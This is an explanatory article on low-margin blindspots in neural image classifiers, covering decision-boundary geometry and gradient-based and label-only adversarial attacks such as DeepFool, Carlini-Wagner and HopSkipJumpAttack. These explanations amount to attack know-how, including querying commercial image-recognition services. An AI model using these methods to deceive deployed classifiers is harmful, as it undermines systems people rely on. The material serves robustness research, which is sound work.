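# Low-margin blindspots in neural classifiers: how small input perturbations expose fragile decisions

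## What it means for a decision boundary to lie close to an input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. A good network correctly labels nearly every picture in a test set it was not trained on. Yet for most of those pictures, there is an almost identical-looking one that the same network mislabels. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A low-margin blindspot is the neighbourhood of a correctly classified input that contains such pictures, where a change too small to alter what the picture shows can still change the label.

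### Pictures as points

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers locate the photograph as a point in a space with 3,072 axes, much as two numbers locate a point on a map. Researchers usually rescale the values from the 0-to-255 range of image files to the range 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. Changing a photograph moves its point, and this movement is called the perturbation.

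For every point in this space, the network computes ten raw scores called logits, one per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities or as the network's confidence. Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so it never changes the prediction.

The space is therefore divided into regions, each with its own label. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary between these regions as the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are tied. A tie between lower-ranked classes, such as the sixth and seventh, does not place an input on the boundary.

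How far a point has moved depends on the measure of distance, or norm. Four norms are common, and the table applies each to two changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value up by one grey level | One value from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | total change | 12.05 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean (straight-line) length | 0.217 | 1 |
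| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.004 | 1 |

The first change is larger under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the second is larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Nobody would notice the first, while the second leaves a bright dot. Biggio and Roli (2017) similarly note in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that attacks limited in ℓ1 tend to produce salt-and-pepper specks, while attacks limited in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ tend to produce a faint blur over the whole picture. None of the four norms models human sight, and calling a perturbation "small" means little without specifying the norm.

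The margin of an input is its distance, in the chosen norm, to the nearest point of the decision boundary. *MMA Training* (2018) describes it as the length of the "shortest successful perturbation". Equivalently, it is the radius of the largest ball around the input inside which the label never changes. Nobody can compute the margin exactly for networks of practical size, so researchers run attack algorithms to estimate it. The smallest successful perturbation they find is an upper bound on the margin.

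### Why a confident prediction can sit next to the boundary

The score gap is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the network classifies the input correctly and zero on the decision boundary. Much of the literature calls it the "logit margin", which is easy to confuse with the margin itself. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the gap, which compares the network's outputs, from the margin, which is a distance between inputs.

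An input's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, depends on both the score gap and how fast the logits change as the input moves. Similarly, a house's distance from the shore depends on both its height above sea level and the slope of the ground, so a house at 100 metres may stand on a cliff edge or a day's drive inland.

The relation can be worked out exactly by hand for a simple classifier. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "cat" and "not cat", and computes one score by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. A positive score means "cat". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat has a score of 1. Because the model has only two classes, this score is also the score gap.

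If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the score falls most when every value with a positive weight decreases by ε and every value with a negative weight increases by ε. Each change lowers the score by 0.01ε, so all 3,072 together lower it by 30.72ε. The score reaches zero when ε = 1/30.72, so the ℓ∞ margin is about 0.033, or roughly 8 grey levels out of 255 per value, provided no value reaches the end of its range first.

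This classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it in ℓ2 distance is perpendicular to the boundary, along the direction of the weights. Moving a distance d toward the boundary lowers the score by d times the ℓ2 norm of the weight vector, which is 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.554. The ℓ2 margin is therefore 1/0.554, about 1.80. The longest possible distance between two pictures, from all black to all white, is 55.4, so the cat is about 3% of that distance from "not cat". Because all the weights here are equal in size, both calculations give the same perturbation, measured in different ways. An attacker who wanted to change as few values as possible would have to change at least 100, because moving one value across its full range shifts the score by only 0.01.

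For flat boundaries, the margin equals the score gap divided by the size of the weights in the "dual" norm (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*). The ℓ2 margin uses the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the ℓ∞ margin uses their ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same point that small adversarial perturbations are possible when the score is small relative to the length of the weights.

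Confidence can rise without any change in the margin. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73% for "cat". Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten raises the score to 10 and the probability to 99.995%. The length of the weight vector also grows tenfold, to 5.54, so the margin is 10/5.54, still 1.80. The boundary does not move, and every picture keeps its label. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) objects to score-based measures of certainty because they depend on how the weights are scaled.

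The margin also depends on the number of pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that with n input values and an average weight size of m, a change of ε per value can move the score by ε·m·n, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights stay at 0.01 and the score at 1, but the input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the ℓ∞ margin drops to 0.00066, a sixth of a grey level. An ordinary image file discards differences that small, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues thought it irrational for a classifier to respond to them. However, this calculation holds the weights and the score fixed as the image grows, and they may not stay fixed in training.

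Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect in a real linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 grey images of digits. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, and 99% after they moved every pixel by 0.25, a quarter of the full range, in the worst direction. The change is easy to see, but people still read the digits without trouble. A deeper network, trained on all ten digits, mislabelled 89.4% of images altered in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Such high confidence in wrong answers means that the scores change steeply across the boundary, so a short step takes the input from a large gap in favour of the right class to a large gap against it.

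With more than two classes, the score gap can also be misleading because the runner-up may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose "dog" outscores "cat" by 1 and "truck" by 3, and the difference between the weight vectors has length 0.2 for "dog" and "cat" but length 1 for "dog" and "truck". Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives a distance of 5 to the "cat" boundary and 3 to the "truck" boundary. The smallest change that moves the input out of "dog" therefore moves it into "truck", even though "cat" scored higher.

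In a deep network the slope also varies from place to place, so no fixed rate converts score gaps into distances, and how well the two agree has to be measured. Ngnawé and colleagues did this for 32 adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained on inputs perturbed to raise the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They estimated each test image's ℓ∞ margin with an attack, ranked the images by margin and by score gap, and computed the Kendall correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for none. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for thirty of the networks, and 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. The network with the lowest correlation came from *MMA Training*, a method designed to enlarge margins directly.

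Suppose an operator flags every image whose score gap falls below a threshold, set to catch 95% of the images with a margin below 8/255. On thirty of the networks, this would also flag between 12% and 33% of the images that are not fragile. On the other two, it would flag about 83% of them, making the warning almost useless. A score gap is easy to compute and can stand in for the margin, but only on a network where someone has checked it against measured distances. Confidence in particular can be a misleading guide. In experiments by Mickisch and colleagues, wrongly classified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, yet the networks usually gave high confidence to both.

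### Distance depends on direction

The margin is the distance to the boundary in the nearest direction, and it does not measure the distance in any other direction. In the linear cat classifier, the boundary is 1.80 away along the direction of the weights but 100 away along any single pixel axis, far outside the range that a pixel value can take. Moving perpendicular to the weights never reaches the boundary, and the 3,072-dimensional input space has 3,071 such directions at right angles to one another.

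The directional margin is the distance to the boundary when the input can move only along a given direction or within a given subspace (a flat slice of the input space, such as all combinations of a few chosen directions). *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally as the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation within a subspace S that changes the label. When S is the whole input space, this is the ordinary margin, which does not show how the distance varies with direction. Restricting S to fine-grained patterns, for example, gives the distance the image can move in those patterns alone before the label flips.

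Two inputs can have the same margin even though the decision boundary around them has a different shape. The boundary may be flat and close to one input on only one side, but close to the other in every direction. Ngnawé and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since the regions around images with equal margins may not be equally dangerous.

Direct measurements suggest that the decision boundary near an input in a real network is not simply a single flat surface. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest boundary point to each, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for fifty directions. On a linear classifier, ignoring limits on pixel values, this search would find only one boundary point with two classes and at most nine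 with ten classes. On the networks they tested, it found boundary points in all fifty directions, at distances that grew only slowly. This is compatible with the earlier inference by Mickisch and colleagues that the boundary is close in a "few" directions and farther away in most, because fifty directions out of 3,072 is still few.

### How researchers found the phenomenon

People were defeating simple classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. In 2013 two groups, taking different approaches, extended the idea to more complex classifiers.

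In security research, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose linear form places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Their method changed an input step by step to lower the classifier's score, up to a set limit on the total change. They first altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7". They then attacked a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Because keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting it, they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear detector.

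Neural networks resisted the plain version of this attack better, but Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to flat regions of the score, where the search had no slope to follow. The networks' resistance is therefore not evidence that the boundary was distant. The attack also looked for confident misclassification within a limit on how much the file could change, rather than measuring the margin. Biggio and colleagues chose this goal because a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to catch by shifting the threshold.

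The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), wanted to understand what deep networks learn. Biggio and Roli write that in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the group looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another, and expected it to visibly alter the object or its background. The changes the group found were almost invisible.

Their main experiment started from a picture x and a wrong label l fixed in advance. They sought the smallest perturbation r for which the network labels x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, and searched for a weighting that gave the smallest perturbation that worked. They tried this on small MNIST networks, on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into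 a thousand classes, and on a network of about a billion weights that others had trained on YouTube images. The method succeeded on every picture they tried. For AlexNet, they printed a random selection of the photographs, all of which the network labelled "ostrich" after the change.

Over 64 such images, the average distortion was a root-mean-square change of 0.006508 per value. This is about 1.7 grey levels, compared with 8.3 in the linear example above. It may overstate the margin, because Szegedy and colleagues chose in advance which wrong class to aim for, and another class may have been nearer.

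A further experiment made it harder to dismiss the finding as a quirk of one network. The MNIST training images were split into two halves, and separate networks were trained on each. Perturbations built against one network fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half in only 5.9% of cases. When the same perturbations were enlarged from an average distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

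Szegedy and colleagues computed the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet could magnify a difference between two inputs. The factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product across the network's eight layers is close to 800,000. They noted that these are upper bounds, so a large value does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out. With a bound this large, even a large gap between class scores guarantees almost nothing about how far an input lies from the decision boundary.

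### The several meanings of "blind spot"

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots", meaning points close to ordinary inputs that the networks misclassify. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of blind spots in the training algorithms, which places the fault in training rather than in the finished network.

Other papers use "blind spot" differently. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a blind spot is a region where training examples are sparse, and images in it still get the right label until someone perturbs them. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a large change to an image that the model ignores. For example, an image labeled "goose" can be changed until it plainly shows a terrier, and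 the model still labels it "goose" with very high confidence.

The phrase "low margin blindspots" comes from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who observe that decision boundaries lie "alarmingly close" to any input and urge people who deploy networks in safety-critical settings to know where these weak places are. They do not define the phrase, but their definition of the margin covers most of its meaning. A full definition would also have to include the input's true class, because a small margin is not always a defect. A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, for example, should lie near the boundary.

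*Mathematical theory of deep learning* works out this condition for a linear classifier and a linear true boundary. If the true boundary is farther from the input than the classifier's boundary, an adversarial example exists. If the angle between the two boundaries is large, one exists even when the classifier's boundary is farther away, because a perturbation can move the input across the classifier's boundary without crossing the true one.

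## How gradient-based attacks find the nearest boundary point

To find the margin of a picture, one has to find the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary. Write x for the picture, δ for the perturbation and g for the score gap. The minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0 and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The double bars stand for whichever norm the researcher has chosen. The first condition puts the altered picture on or past the boundary. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, so the picture remains valid. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) states the problem in this form.

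A division gave the answer for the linear cat classifier, but no such formula exists for a deep network. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means their input space splits into regions where the logits are exact linear functions of the pixels. Inside one region the boundary is made of flat pieces, and the distance to a flat piece is easy to compute. But a large network has far too many regions to check, and any of them may contain the nearest piece of boundary. Croce and Hein note that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case without its running time exploding as the network grows. Exact solvers exist for some small networks, but they need too much computation for large ones. The problem is also non-convex, so a search can settle on a boundary point that is closer than all its neighbours but not the closest overall.

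Many attacks solve a different problem. The fixed-budget problem is

maximise L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1,

where L is the network's loss for the correct label and ε is a limit set in advance. Its solution is the picture that the network gets most badly wrong within the limit. A successful attack shows that the margin is at most ε, but not how much smaller it is. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded.

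Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, show that a fixed-budget attack can return a point much farther away than the nearest boundary point. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each picture's patterns instead of its pixels. For one picture, an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 returned an altered version 0.494 away, but the nearest boundary point they could find was only 0.178 away. Another picture was 2.14 from the boundary, so an attack limited to 0.5 could not reach it.

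A researcher can estimate an image's margin by repeating a fixed-budget attack at many values of ε. A minimum-norm attack avoids this repetition because it returns a single distance for each image. These distances give the estimated robust accuracy at any ε, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose distance exceeds ε.

### Following the slope of the loss

The attacks in this section all use gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. It can be computed by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to compute gradients with respect to the weights. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers in one "backward pass", which takes an amount of computation comparable to running the network forward. The attacker needs full access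 to the network to do this.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. Under that assumption, the most damaging change within the limit moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, as with the cat classifier. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this step is exactly the most damaging one.

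In a deep network, the slope at x may differ from the slope at a distance ε, and the method doesn't check for this. It needs only one gradient per picture, but it measures distance poorly. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) tried to measure distance with it by choosing, for each network, the smallest ε that made the network mislabel 90% of the pictures. On four small networks, these values were two to three times the average ℓ∞ distances that their own method found. Part of that difference comes from using one ε for all pictures. They also found that on some datasets no ε, however large, made the network mislabel every picture.

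Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead, and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π returns the point to the allowed region if a step leaves it. In ℓ∞, if a pixel starts at grey level 100 and the budget is 8 levels, any result above 108 becomes 108 and any below 92 becomes 92. Researchers usually start the attack from a random point within the budget and often run it several times from different starts.

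In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their final losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues inferred that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points with a far higher loss.

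That result supports projected gradient descent as a solver for the fixed-budget problem, and the method became a standard tool for adversarial training. We can infer little about the margin from it, because two end points with the same loss may lie past parts of the boundary that are at quite different distances from the input. The attack also keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, since a more confident mistake has a higher loss. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rejected projected gradient descent for their margin measurements because it works within a fixed norm.

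### DeepFool

DeepFool addresses the minimum-norm problem by pretending, at each step, that the network is linear. Suppose it classifies the original picture as class a. Starting from that picture, the algorithm repeats four operations:

1. For every other class k, compute the gap gₖ = zₐ − zₖ between the two logits, and the gradient ∇gₖ of that gap.
2. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary as gₖ / ‖∇gₖ‖₂.
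3. Pick the class with the smallest estimate and move by −gₖ∇gₖ / ‖∇gₖ‖₂², which is the shortest step to that boundary if the network really is linear.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

The second operation is the division from the earlier example. In that example, "truck" had a lower score than "cat" but a nearer boundary, so DeepFool would move toward "truck". For other norms, the division uses the dual norm of the gradient.

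With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method can get ever closer to the zero without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the picture over the boundary. They state that the algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool's main advantage is speed. In 2015 tests, it usually needed fewer than three steps, and on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks it took about a second or less per image on a laptop. The optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues took from two seconds to more than fifty, and its perturbations were slightly larger. DeepFool's slowest part is computing a gradient for every class it compares, which adds up with a thousand classes, so implementations let the user limit the number. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose DeepFool for its speed and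 adapted it to search within subspaces. They considered heavier attacks harder to tune and thought that these generally found very similar perturbations.

Croce and Hein trace its weakness to the third operation. Each step is the shortest one from the current point, chosen without reference to the original picture, so after a few steps the total path may deviate from the shortest route.

### A worked example with a circle

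The length of a linear step can be wrong even when its direction is right. Take an input with only two values, x and y, and the classifier

f(x, y) = x² + y² − 4.

The classifier outputs a negative value inside the circle of radius 2 centered at the origin and a positive value outside it, so the circle is the decision boundary. The point (1, 0) lies inside, and its margin is 1, the distance to the nearest boundary point, (2, 0).

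At (1, 0), f is −3 and its gradient (2x, 2y) is (2, 0), which has length 2. DeepFool divides 3 by 2 and takes a step of length 1.5, to (2.5, 0). There f is 2.25, so the label has changed and the algorithm stops. It reports a distance of 1.5, or 1.53 with the extra 2%, but the true margin is 1. The step is too long because the slope increases from 2 at the start to 4 at the boundary, while the linear estimate treats it as a constant 2.

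A binary search along the segment fixes this. The starting point is inside and the end point is outside, so the boundary lies between them. Halfway, at a distance of 0.75, the label is "inside", so the search moves to the outer half. The label is "outside" at 1.125 and "inside" at 0.9375. Ten halvings shrink the interval around the true value of 1 to less than 0.002. Each halving requires one run of the classifier and no gradient.

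When the attack starts on the other side of the boundary, at (3, 0), its linear steps are too short. The margin is again 1, but the first step is 5/6 (0.833) and leaves the point outside the circle. The next two steps have lengths 0.160 and 0.006. The total approaches 1 from below without reaching it, so the point crosses the boundary only because of the extra 2%.

Changing the classifier to x² + 4y² − 4 flattens the circle into an ellipse that rises only 1 unit above its centre. At (1, 0) the classifier's value is still −3 and its gradient is still (2, 0), so DeepFool takes the same step to (2.5, 0). The binary search again returns (2, 0), at a distance of 1. But the nearest boundary point is now (1.333, 0.745), at a distance of 0.816, and its direction from the start is about 66 degrees away from the gradient. The binary search cannot find this point because it changes only the length of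 the step, not its direction.

A different starting point can help. If the attack restarts from (1, 0.5), one DeepFool step leads to (1.2, 0.9), which is outside the ellipse. A binary search between that point and the original (1, 0) finds the boundary at a distance of 0.827, slightly above the true margin.

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin. The classifier labels the perturbed image differently from the original, so the boundary crosses the straight line between the two images, and the nearest boundary point can't be farther from the original than that crossing. The bound may be loose, and the attack's output doesn't show by how much.

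Without a point where the label has actually changed, a linear estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. In the circle example, it was too high from one side and too low from the other. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared linear estimates with the distances to the nearest boundary points they found on their ship-and-plane network. They found those points by directly minimising the distance under the condition that the two classes tie. They used several general-purpose optimisers, which almost always gave the same result. The linear estimate was about half the measured distance for pictures very close to the boundary, and for others it was too small by a factor of 20 or more.

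When they instead searched along the gradient's direction until the label changed, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the shortest one they had found. Most of the error on that network was therefore in the length, which takes little computation to correct. The direction was less reliable for pictures far from the boundary, where the gradient tended to point further away from the nearest boundary point. For 7% of the pictures, the search line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

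### Turning the label condition into a penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took a slower route. The minimum-norm problem is awkward for an optimiser because the label either changes or doesn't, and a condition of that kind gives no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty that shrinks gradually as the picture approaches the boundary. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

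minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h = max(0, highest logit among the other classes − zₜ).

The penalty h is positive while any other class scores higher than class t, and zero otherwise. When h is zero, the optimiser only has to reduce the length of the perturbation, so it moves the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again.

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the length. In the circle example, h is 4 − x² − y² inside the circle and zero outside. With c = 0.4, the total is lowest at a distance of 0.67 from (1, 0), which is still inside the circle, so the attack fails. With c = 0.5 or more, it is lowest at a distance of exactly 1, which is on the boundary. On a real network, a large c is also a problem because the early steps move in whichever direction reduces the penalty fastest, regardless of length. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest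 c that works is usually a good choice, though the right value differs from picture to picture. They searched for it in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps per picture, but 1,000 steps per round were generally enough to come close to the final result.

The form of the penalty also matters. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions on MNIST, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as long as the best. Penalties built on softmax probabilities did badly because the probabilities barely change around a confidently classified picture. In one case, the penalty's average slope was about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large near the boundary. Logits change much more evenly along the way, so several later attacks use them.

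To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and let the optimiser vary w freely. They also addressed a problem that earlier work had largely ignored, that rounding to the 256 levels of an image file can undo a very small perturbation. When it did, they adjusted pixel values one at a time until the attack worked again.

They designed the new attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every picture. This showed that a network can look robust merely because the search for its boundary is weak. Penalty methods are still used where accuracy matters more than speed. In their 2026 measurements, Paiton and colleagues also minimise a weighted sum of a loss term and the perturbation's length, using a binary search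 to find the weight, and they require that the label has changed.

### Newer attacks that stay near the boundary

Later minimum-norm attacks are designed to get close to this accuracy in far fewer steps. The fast adaptive boundary attack of Croce and Hein starts from the same linear estimate as DeepFool but also uses the original picture to choose each step. At each iteration it approximates the nearest class boundary with a flat surface, finds the points on that surface closest to the current picture and to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the point closest to the original is small when the current picture is near the boundary, and it never exceeds a fixed cap. Both computations keep pixel values within their limits, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits and clips the values afterwards.

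Whenever the new picture has a different label, the attack records it and moves 10% of the way back to the original before continuing. Without the slight overshoot that the attack normally adds, the first three iterations in the circle example give distances of 1.5, 1.026 and 1.002. After the last iteration, the attack runs the network three more times to search along the segment back to the original. It can also restart from random points at half the best distance found so far, as in the ellipse example.

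Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of the attack. The user doesn't have to set a step size. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't move the boundary, and it doesn't change the attack's result either. It can change the result of the ordinary form of projected gradient descent, because the loss there depends on the probabilities.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, instead adapted projected gradient descent so that its budget changes as it runs. Their fast minimum-norm attack alternates between adjusting ε and adjusting δ. Until it has found a picture with a different label, it sets

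ε = ‖δ‖ + g(x + δ) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖,

with the dual norm in the denominator. This is the distance already covered plus a linear estimate of the distance left, so in the circle example the first budget would be 1.5. After the first success, the attack shrinks ε by a small percentage each time the current picture is misclassified and enlarges it by a small percentage each time it is not. Between these adjustments it takes one gradient step that lowers the score gap, and projects the result back to within ε of the original.

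The picture therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while also moving along it towards a closer point. The attack gradually reduces both step sizes so that the picture oscillates less. Each round needs only about one forward and one backward pass, and the method works in all four norms. However, it stops at a point that is only the closest among its neighbours, and the result depends on the step sizes. The version described in *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning these settings automatically, begins with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

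The ℓ0 norm needs separate treatment, because the number of changed values jumps by whole units and has no slope. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with the smooth sum

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A pixel value that changes by 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum. A change of 0.1 adds 0.91, a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. The attack minimises this sum divided by the number of pixel values, plus a penalty on the score gap that becomes zero once the label changes.

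The smooth sum alone would leave many tiny changes, each of which would count fully in the true ℓ0 norm. So after every step, the attack sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. The attack raises it while the network misclassifies the picture, to remove more changes, and lowers it when the network gives the original label again. Cinà and colleagues use the same settings for every network and picture, which avoids Carlini and Wagner's search for c. They run 1,000 steps per picture.

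None of these methods finds the shortest perturbation for every picture. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore run several and keep the shortest perturbation found for each picture. Their collection includes the fast minimum-norm attack, σ-zero and a new variant of projected gradient descent. The variant shrinks the normally fixed budget after each success, which makes the method usable for measuring distance.

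### Aiming at a particular class

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong class chosen in advance. Their formulas differ only slightly. A targeted version of projected gradient descent lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The targeted fast minimum-norm attack replaces the correct class with the chosen class in the score gap and flips the sign. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool has no targeted version in its standard form.

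The margin is the distance to the nearest wrong class, so a single targeted run can overstate it badly. Carlini and Wagner ran a targeted attack on an MNIST network for every wrong class. The average ℓ2 distance was 1.94 to the easiest class, 3.47 to a class picked at random and 6.03 to the hardest. Only the first average estimates the margin, and picking targets at random would have given a distance almost twice as large.

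Targeted runs can improve an estimate of the margin. An untargeted attack heads early towards the class that looks nearest from the starting point, but another class may be closer. Running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result is often more accurate, according to Carlini and Wagner, but it takes nine runs per picture with ten classes and 999 with a thousand. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they instead sampled 100 target classes for each picture. Scionis and colleagues target only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, and if a run aimed at "truck" produces "ship" at a shorter distance, they count that too.

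## Finding the boundary without access to the model's gradients

A gradient-based attack needs the network's weights, which companies that sell image recognition over the internet rarely publish. Customers send a picture and get back a label, sometimes with a confidence score. Score-based attacks use these scores, while decision-based, or label-only, attacks use only the label. Each picture sent is a query, and attackers try to use few queries because services charge for them and limit their rate.

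The model's label for a picture shows which side of the decision boundary the picture is on. If two pictures are on opposite sides, a binary search between them can find a point on the boundary, as in the circle example. The hard part is finding a direction in which the boundary is close.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective label-only attack on deep networks for ImageNet photographs. Their Boundary Attack starts far from the original, at a picture that already has a different label, and works its way back. In the untargeted version this picture is random noise. In the targeted version it is any picture of the chosen class. Each step then has two parts:

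1. Move a short way in a random direction, adjusted so that the distance to the original stays the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original, and keep the new picture if its label is wrong too.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the boundary bends noticeably within a single step, so the attack shortens its steps. It also shortens the inward moves when too many of them fail, and the search ends when their length approaches zero.

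On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack's median ℓ2 distance was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings. It took about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Ten runs on one picture ended at essentially two different boundary points, at similar distances from the picture.

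A label-only attack can find a close boundary even when vanishing gradients prevent a gradient-based attack from finding it. On networks trained with defensive distillation, the fast gradient sign method failed, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its perturbations were longer than on ordinary networks, by about 8% for MNIST and about 50% for CIFAR-10.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

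The Boundary Attack discards its failed moves, although they also carry information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) use that information in *HopSkipJumpAttack* to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Their attack repeats four operations:

1. Run a binary search between the original and the current misclassified picture, and stop just past the boundary.
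2. Query B random probes around that point, each a short distance away in a random direction u of length 1. Score a probe φ = +1 if its label is wrong and −1 if the original label returns.
3. Estimate the normal as the sum of (φ − φ̄)u over all probes, divided by B − 1, where φ̄ is the average score.
4. Step along this estimate into the misclassified region, halving the step if the label reverts to the original. Then start again.

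The fourth operation moves the picture away from the boundary, but the next binary search brings it back to a boundary point closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the line y = 1, and the current picture is at (2, 1), a distance of 2.24 from the original. The first step is as long as this distance, so it moves the picture to (2, 3.24). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.62, 1), which is only 1.18 from the original. A second round reduces the distance to 1.06, close to the true margin of 1.

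Chen and colleagues prove that with exact normals, suitable step sizes and a smooth boundary, the process converges to a point where the line to the original input is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest boundary point has this property, but so can points farther away, such as (2, 0) on the earlier ellipse.

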